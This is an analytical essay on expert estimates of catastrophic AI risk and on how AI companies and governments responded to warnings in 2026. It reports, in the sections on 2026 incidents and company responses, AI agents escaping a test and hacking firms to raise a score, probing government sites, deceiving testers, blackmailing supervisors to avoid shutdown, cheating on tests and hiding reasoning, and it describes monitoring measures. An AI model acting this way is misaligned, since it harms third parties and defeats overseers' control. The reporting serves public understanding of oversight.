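| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | More than 40% said at least 10% |
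| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | Chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some refused to guess |

Researchers in the UCL survey named only their greatest worry, so the figure for extinction can't show how many take it seriously, although people often cite it to show that hardly any do. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which she can already see. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, the problem in the second claim. Adding every related category, such as disempowerment and superintelligent systems, brings the total to 12% at most. The survey is better evidence of researchers' general view of AI. Some 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

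The wording of the AI Impacts questions also affected the answers. One group was asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Many people answered exactly 10%, so a small difference between the groups could move the median from 5% to 10%. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% in the first group and 51% in the second.

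Critics object that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also links the AI Impacts survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. That is a good answer to the charge of selection bias, but it also means many of the answers were first impressions. About 15% of those invited to the AI Impacts survey took part. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6% for its survey, but that counts everyone who opened it. The 4,260 usable answers are about 4% of the invitations.

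Field's sample has worse problems. Only about 10% of the people he invited replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers among them from an AI safety fellowship he belonged to. His most quoted finding is that the least concerned respondents knew the least about the safety literature, which suggests that many researchers who dismiss the warning have not examined it. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. But familiarity with that idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Concern may also lead people to the literature, just as people who believe in astrology are probably more likely to know its vocabulary. When Field had participants read short passages about AI risk, their views hardly changed.

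Most of the 59 safety leaders had chosen their careers because they thought the danger was serious, and the question they answered covered extinction from any cause. Self-selection can push estimates even higher. The audience at a Harvard talk on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50% before the talk began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

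The forecasting panel's 2% and the 5% from AI Impacts are estimates for different events. According to Insider.gr's summary of a *Bloomberg* article, the panel considered disasters that kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Its estimate excludes a permanent loss of control that killed few people, as well as anything after 2050.

Only a minority of AI researchers therefore believe that AI will probably destroy humanity, but putting the chance at several per cent is not a minority view. Opinion may also have shifted since the large surveys. In 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic, and 39% preferred faster progress. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful systems and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. The poll is small and its questions differ from the earlier survey's, so the size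 of any shift is uncertain. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of the poll's respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

### What the probabilities are worth

Individuals' estimates vary even more than the survey results. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Hinton says anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

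Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on these guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they argue that an estimate needs either a record of similar events or a reliable theory. Insurers have records of car accidents and astronomers have a theory of how asteroids move, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither. The historical record of warnings supports them on the lack of similar events, since it gives starting odds from 6% to 58% depending on which warnings one thinks are similar.

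Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not show that governments can do without an estimate. AI Impacts replies that a decision to regulate a technology, or to rush it, already depends on a judgment about how dangerous it is. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case against measures that demand large sacrifices than against those that demand small ones. They point out that a government owes people an explanation when it makes them give something up, and that an expert's estimate of 10% is a poor explanation.

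Others have tried to improve the guesses by asking superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has a track record on this subject. Skill at predicting elections a year ahead may not carry over to predicting a new technology decades ahead.

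AI systems can now give estimates too, but these add little. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers varied far more, with the middle nine-tenths ranging from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published polls and other human writing. Because of that shared source, the 241 models count as very few independent experts. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes risk forecasts from AI models, which could have the same weakness.

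Estimates also change as people repeat them. Scher told TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He took the higher of the two medians and left out disempowerment, which people could survive. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened that period to about four years.

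### Who warns, who doubts and what they gain

Credentials cannot settle this dispute. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could end human civilisation, while LeCun thinks this is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Their expertise in how AI systems learn bears on the first two claims, but none of them is an expert on competition between states, and nobody is an expert on losing control to a machine, because it has never happened.

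Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has no obvious financial reason to warn. Bengio runs a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI, so he gains a little if people worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their income and reputations depend on the danger, and they would find it hard to change their minds. But Yudkowsky has been warning for more than twenty years, and for most of that time it brought him no fame and little money.

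Jacob Coxon probably gave something up by issuing his warning. He had worked on the early training of models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned on 8 September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right, because a sincere person can be mistaken. What he knew from the inside matters more than what he gave up. Hubinger made his statement in response. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). These three men work in a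 small field where people read one another closely, so they count as fewer than three independent witnesses.

The doubters have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has a company developing an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if people think those models are limited. He also has a serious worry of his own, that a few companies will control AI and, through it, what everyone reads. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suits it. His investments and his politics both favour fast development. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics with less at stake, as is Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender argues that language models imitate the form of language without understanding it, and that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing.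 All three have written sceptical books, so they have reputations to protect, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the Irish Times that some people may forecast doom partly as marketing. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power, and strict rules may hurt a company's smaller rivals more than the company itself. These incentives could explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, talks of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe (Axios reports the figure as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of extinction). An outsider can't tell how much of such a statement is sincere, so it should have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

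Marketing does not explain most of the other warnings. Yudkowsky began warning before there was anything to sell, Coxon attacked both of his former employers, and the typical AI Impacts respondent was a researcher who gained nothing by answering 5%. A decision-maker who ignored everything the heads of AI companies say about danger would still face much the same disagreement.

Reassurance can also be marketing, and some evidence suggests that commercial interests affect it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed most that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. However, only about 18 people in his sample worked in industry. The gap between safety researchers and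 everyone else is much larger, and it probably reflects both what safety researchers have studied and why they chose to study it.

Véliz also points out that the people who decide how fast to build AI do not carry most of the risk, and she compares them to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. Her point applies whatever the speakers' motives, because an AI company that slowed down alone would lose business at once, while a catastrophe would harm everybody. AI companies are therefore in the same position as the firms around the polluted lake, which makes the third claim plausible even if every company is sincere about safety.

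Readers can test each side by asking whether it would accept the same kind of evidence if that evidence pointed the other way. AI companies show investors charts that project rising capability into the future, so they can't consistently dismiss the same projections as speculation when someone uses them to warn of danger. People who treat one alarming test result as proof of danger should say how much one reassuring result would lower their estimate of the risk.

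### How earlier predictions turned out

Both sides have made predictions that failed.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | It did not arrive |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will surpass radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists five years later |
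| OpenAI, 2019: the language model GPT-2 may be too dangerous to release in full | OpenAI released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year |
| Superforecasters, 2022: about a 2% chance that AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |

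The table is selective, and a different choice of examples could favour either side. Among the wrong predictions, though, those who warned often expected harm too early, while those who doubted underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve.

AI researchers have also brought their forecasts forward. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, they gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, the date was 2047. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts on a forecasting panel in 2025 mostly expected far slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

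The doubters' wrong forecasts support the first claim, and they are a reason to give less weight to anyone whose main argument is that such systems are generations away. They are much weaker evidence for the other three claims, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it.

The incidents of summer 2026 bear on the second claim. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test without the researchers running it knowing. Insider.gr reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. In earlier simulations, models had tried to deceive their testers or to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Theorists deserve credit for predicting this kind of behaviour since at least 2008, when no system was capable of it.

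Suppose such incidents are twice as likely if developers can't reliably set a system's aims as if they can. The doubter's figure for the second claim then rises from 20% to 33%, and her total rises from 0.4% to 0.7%. The total rises from 6% to 8% for the person in between, and from 26% to 31% for the alarmed one. All three should be more worried, but the incidents can't bring them close to agreement, because most of their disagreement is about the other claims.

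The incidents are not evidence that people will lose control permanently. Developers found out what had happened and could still shut the models down. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Axios cites, concluded before that summer that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Poor security also explains part of what happened, and companies can fix security more easily than a system's aims.

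Decision-makers will soon be able to check some current AI forecasts and see who best understands the pace of progress, before the larger questions have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, experts and superforecasters both predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours.

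### Nuclear weapons, leaded petrol and Y2K

People on both sides argue by analogy. Those who warn about AI often compare it with nuclear weapons, whose inventors also feared what they had made. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American bomb project correctly warned that using the bomb against Japan would start an arms race. Others overstated the danger, as when the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless countries limited them.

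The bomb's designers also worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a fear closer to the present one about AI. They calculated the energy such a fire would gain and lose, and found that it could not sustain itself. AI researchers have no equivalent theory for checking the second or fourth claim. The comparison with the bomb is also a poor guide to policy. Making a bomb takes rare material and large factories that inspectors can find, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's files and enough computers can run it. The systems described in the warning also pursue goals, which bombs don't do.

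Leaded petrol is a better guide to how an industry behaves. Its makers controlled most of the research on it, and AI companies control the most capable models and much of what outsiders can learn about them. But the makers of leaded petrol publicly denied that it was dangerous, whereas several heads of AI companies publicly warn about the dangers of AI. Lead also does its damage gradually, and governments could still remove it after fifty years of terrible harm, but if the fourth claim is true, nobody will be able to correct the mistake with AI.

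The comparison with Y2K, which doubters prefer, is weak evidence for staying calm about advanced AI. Programmers knew what the Y2K fault was, how to fix it and when it would strike, and each company that repaired its computers protected itself. AI developers have no agreed fix and no date by which they would need one, and much of the benefit of their caution goes to others. Y2K is more useful as a reminder that ten years without a disaster would not settle whether the warnings were right.

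### What the range of probabilities implies for action

A decision-maker can take some measures without first choosing among estimates that range from 0.4% to 25%, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the action threshold for those measures (their cost divided by the loss they would prevent).

In the invented example below, the loss is $1,000 trillion, less than ten years of the world's economic output. That is a very low figure for the end of humanity, so it avoids the objection that a big enough imaginary loss can justify anything. The probabilities are roughly those of the superforecasters, the expert panel, the AI Impacts survey and the safety leaders. They refer to somewhat different events, so the table is only a rough guide.

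| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Threshold | 0.4% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and better containment | $10 billion | 1% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slowing development by a year | $1.5 trillion | 5% | 3% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halting it for decades | $50 trillion | 50% | 10% | No | No | No | Yes |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is four times the probability needed to justify testing, and far too large to dismiss as a case of Pascal's mugging. So a government could pay for testing without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

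The disagreement matters for the costlier measures, and so do the estimates of loss and cost. If the loss were ten times as large, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its value, and a 2% chance would justify even the halt. If advanced AI would cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, the halt would cost far more than $50 trillion and its threshold would rise. Anyone who argues for or against a halt relies on guesses about the loss and the cost as well as the probability of doom.

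The most important estimate may be how well a measure works. President Trump objects to slowing down because China might gain an advantage. If one country slowed and its rivals did not, the year's delay might remove only 0.5% of the risk instead of 5%. The threshold for justifying the delay would then rise from 3% to 30%, which is higher than the safety leaders' median estimate of the risk. An agreement that other countries kept would lower the threshold again, regardless of how dangerous anyone believed AI to be.

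## How companies and governments have responded to warnings about AI

AI companies and governments have responded to these warnings with statements, pauses, outside inspectors and draft laws. Some of these steps took time or money, while others only recorded a concern. The reason for each step also matters, because a company that slows down only after an accident will be too late if the first serious accident can't be reversed.

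### Open letters

In March 2023, thousands of people signed a letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading companies did. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures helped draw attention to the danger, but the statement didn't commit them to any action.

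In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. It asked AI companies to drop agreements that stopped staff from criticising them, and not to punish people who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had stopped enforcing such agreements against former employees because of press reports that it could cancel their shares.

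In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100,000 others signed. No company changed course, but eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence.

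*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came from employees of AI companies. More than 1,100 signed it at first, and Willison (2026) gives a figure of 1,324 a few days later. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is a milder request than the call to slow down that CNN described in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

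OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces its statement, which places the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future". The endorsement therefore did not require OpenAI to slow down in July.

### What made companies slow down

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test, reached the internet and hacked into two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face, to get a better score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning (training by reward),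 with the largest planned run still on hold.

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was a promise it had made in advance. Under rules it first published in 2023, it must have suitable safeguards before it goes ahead with a model that may be capable of the most serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that capability in a coming model called Astra, and slowed its development. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. A test result therefore led OpenAI to take a costly measure before the model had harmed anyone, which is how a trigger should work. The weakness is that OpenAI ran the test and judged the result itself.

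Anthropic had made a similar promise, to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but withdrew it in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said the safeguards in its own 186-page report made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings failed in much the same way, because the people it was meant to restrain could lift it.

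OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes this pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed other incidents from the summer. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) describes those incidents. Agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, and took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The agents do not appear to have exposed anything private.

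Three days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were worried. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic's main delays came in the autumn. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November until January at the earliest. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

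| Step | What prompted it | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Two weeks of some training, and a longer wait for the largest run |
| OpenAI's autumn pause | A model that gained internet access | Eleven days of work on its most capable models |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers' concerns | An earlier release |
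| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, by Amodei's account | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve the next | Worry about AI that improves itself | 14 days per model |

The middle column lists no open letters or resignations. Letters may still have made the pauses easier to defend. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its summer pause "pacing", a word that echoes the employees' letter, although the break-in came first.

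The changes to daily practice may matter more than the pauses, because they continue after training resumes. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

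However, an hour is a long time for software that can act in seconds, and much of this still depends on the company's own judgement. In September OpenAI wrote that it wanted "safety cases", the structured arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that something is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says that making them equally rigorous for AI will be hard. By November the company reported that it had introduced them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both continue to build stronger models.

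### Employees who speak up

Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) counted at least ten people who had left AI companies over safety by June 2025, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported further departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026. Neither company seems to have changed much in response, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that month.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had more effect, partly because colleagues who were staying backed him up. Evan Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. Coxon said executives admitted their fear in private but softened their language in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) cautions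 that outsiders can't check warnings this vague. But if Marks and Coxon are right, anyone who relied on executives' statements to the press would have underestimated the alarm inside the companies, as happened in Britain in early 2020.

By 11 September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*) notes that agreement could be difficult. The next day, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The timing suggests that the resignation contributed, but Amodei gave two other reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and the growing use of AI to build its own successors (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

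On 24 November Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They worried that training by reward teaches models to cheat on tests, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people checking it. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Both companies accepted in their replies that there is a risk, but neither committed to a particular step. Casar said the American people deserve to hear from these employees directly, according to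 IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### What the law protects

Employees who go public have only limited legal protection. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

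SB 53's new protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, might not have qualified. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also does not protect people who take their worries to a journalist, as Axios' sources did.

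The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. EU protection against retaliation has covered such reports since 2 August 2026, but it does not cover warnings about dangers that break no rule, and it can be hard to know what the rules require. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty unclear. OpenAI did not report an incident from May 2026 and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

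The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would extend whistleblower protections but has not become law. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody had broken a law, and override contracts in which people sign these rights away. Complaints would begin at the Department of Labor, as they do under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so its protections would depend heavily on how officials interpret the law.

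### Evaluators inside the companies

Employees' warnings would be easier to judge if somebody independent could check them. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. They can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and that those on the lowest of three tiers need its permission to publish.

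OpenAI followed in mid-November by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six companies have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

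Outsiders do find problems. Transluce, for example, reported an attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that detail when Condon wrote about it.

The arrangement still has weaknesses. The companies choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported that both at first sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish. To judge a risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are a reason to use several evaluators, preferably with different funders.

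Embedded evaluators are one of the more substantial responses so far. Unlike an open letter, they can find out whether a company is keeping its promises. But they have no power to stop a company's actions, and the companies could presumably end the arrangement.

### Why companies that warn keep building

Critics often ask why executives don't stop if they believe the danger is real. *Pacing the Frontier* answers that no company can bear the consequences of stopping alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms around the polluted lake faced one too.

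The table gives invented payoffs for one company with a single rival.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | 10 | 0 |
| **The company races** | 12 | 4 |

Racing gives each company a better result in both columns, so both race and each ends up with 4 instead of 10. A company in this position can recognize the danger, sincerely ask for a law that binds everyone, and keep racing until it gets one. As in the lake example, a large enough fine would also change its choice.

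But suppose that racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 8, because a company that wins the race alone may still cause a disaster. The company would then rather slow down if it could be sure that its rival would too. With a probability *q* that the rival slows, slowing is the better choice when

**10q > 8q + 4(1 − q)**

which means when *q* is above two-thirds. In that case the obstacle is distrust, and inspectors who could confirm that the rival had slowed might be enough without any fines. Altman has said that pacing is "in everyone's interest", which fits either table. If the second is closer to the truth, embedded evaluators are worth more than their lack of formal power suggests.

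The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow down. If there are four rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or 66%. That is just below two-thirds, so the company should race if one defector is enough to spoil the agreement.

Competition law is another difficulty, because rivals who agree to limit what they develop may be breaking it. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to reduce the legal risk.

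Anthropic argues that dropping its pause commitment does more than avoid lost business, because the world is safer with a careful company at the front. Whether that is true depends on how rivals react. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, with a 10% chance of disaster if the careful one does and a 20% chance if the careless one does. The average risk is 15%, compared with 20% if the careful company leaves, so it reduces the risk by staying in the race. But if its presence makes both companies hurry, and that raises both risks by more than a third, everyone would be safer if it left. The blogger quoted earlier makes a similar objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), arguing that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race as well. Any company can also justify racing this way by convincing itself that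 it is the careful one.

The events of 2026 weaken the claim that nobody can slow down alone. OpenAI paused twice and held back a model, and Anthropic delayed its next one by at least six weeks around the time it sold shares to the public. Both companies are still leaders, so evidently they can lose a few weeks without falling behind.

They may not be able to do much more. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. He also thinks the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much caution a worried company will accept while its rivals don't have to wait.

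### Proposals for binding rules

Amodei's other proposals of 30 November would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Companies would also have to give evaluators access, submit to independent tests and meet safety thresholds before going further, and the government could block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large and that companies can build it safely. Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better.

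Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would leave stronger state laws in force and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
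| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator with power to block dangerous models | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval at release would come too late for an accident during testing |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

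The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so approval at release would not have prevented it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. That 18-month delay is just as serious a problem if Amodei is right about timing. He warned in September that badly behaved agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage within six to twelve months.

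The Sanders–Casar bill goes further than all three because it would ban superintelligence outright. It would also do the most to remove the incentive to race, at least among American companies. But it would require the largest sacrifice, so it needs the strongest evidence.

### The case for moving slowly

The best argument for caution about new rules is that delay can kill people too. Suppose an AI model would lead to treatments that save 10,000 lives a year, and a safety test holds it up for three months, causing 2,500 deaths. If the test would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, it would save more lives than it loses only if that chance were otherwise above 0.5% (2,500/500,000). For an ordinary model with a far smaller chance of disaster, the test would do more harm than good. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about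 AI, so a long halt could also financially hurt people who have never used it.

This is a good reason to test only the most capable models and test them quickly. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's waiting period, during which a company could not use a new model to build the next one but doctors could still use it.

Another argument is that rules protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he predicted that models would have to wait for approval, like drivers at a licensing office. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to him, quotes him as accepting that loss of control is a legitimate worry. But in May 2025, before the incidents of 2026, he said there was no evidence for the level of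 alarm.

Anthropic has tried to answer the charge of regulatory capture. The framework it published with an earlier essay by Amodei would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would be exempt, but the rules could apply to it as it grew. Developers that give their models away also can't control what users do with them. A law written around Anthropic's way of working might therefore suit Anthropic best.

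Some critics fear the opposite kind of capture, in which companies get rules too weak to restrain them. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) recall that technology companies once answered calls to ban police use of facial recognition by supporting milder rules. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that fell well short of a ban. They warn that a weak federal AI law could do similar damage if it also stopped states from passing stronger ones. Amodei's November proposals avoid that problem, since he wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

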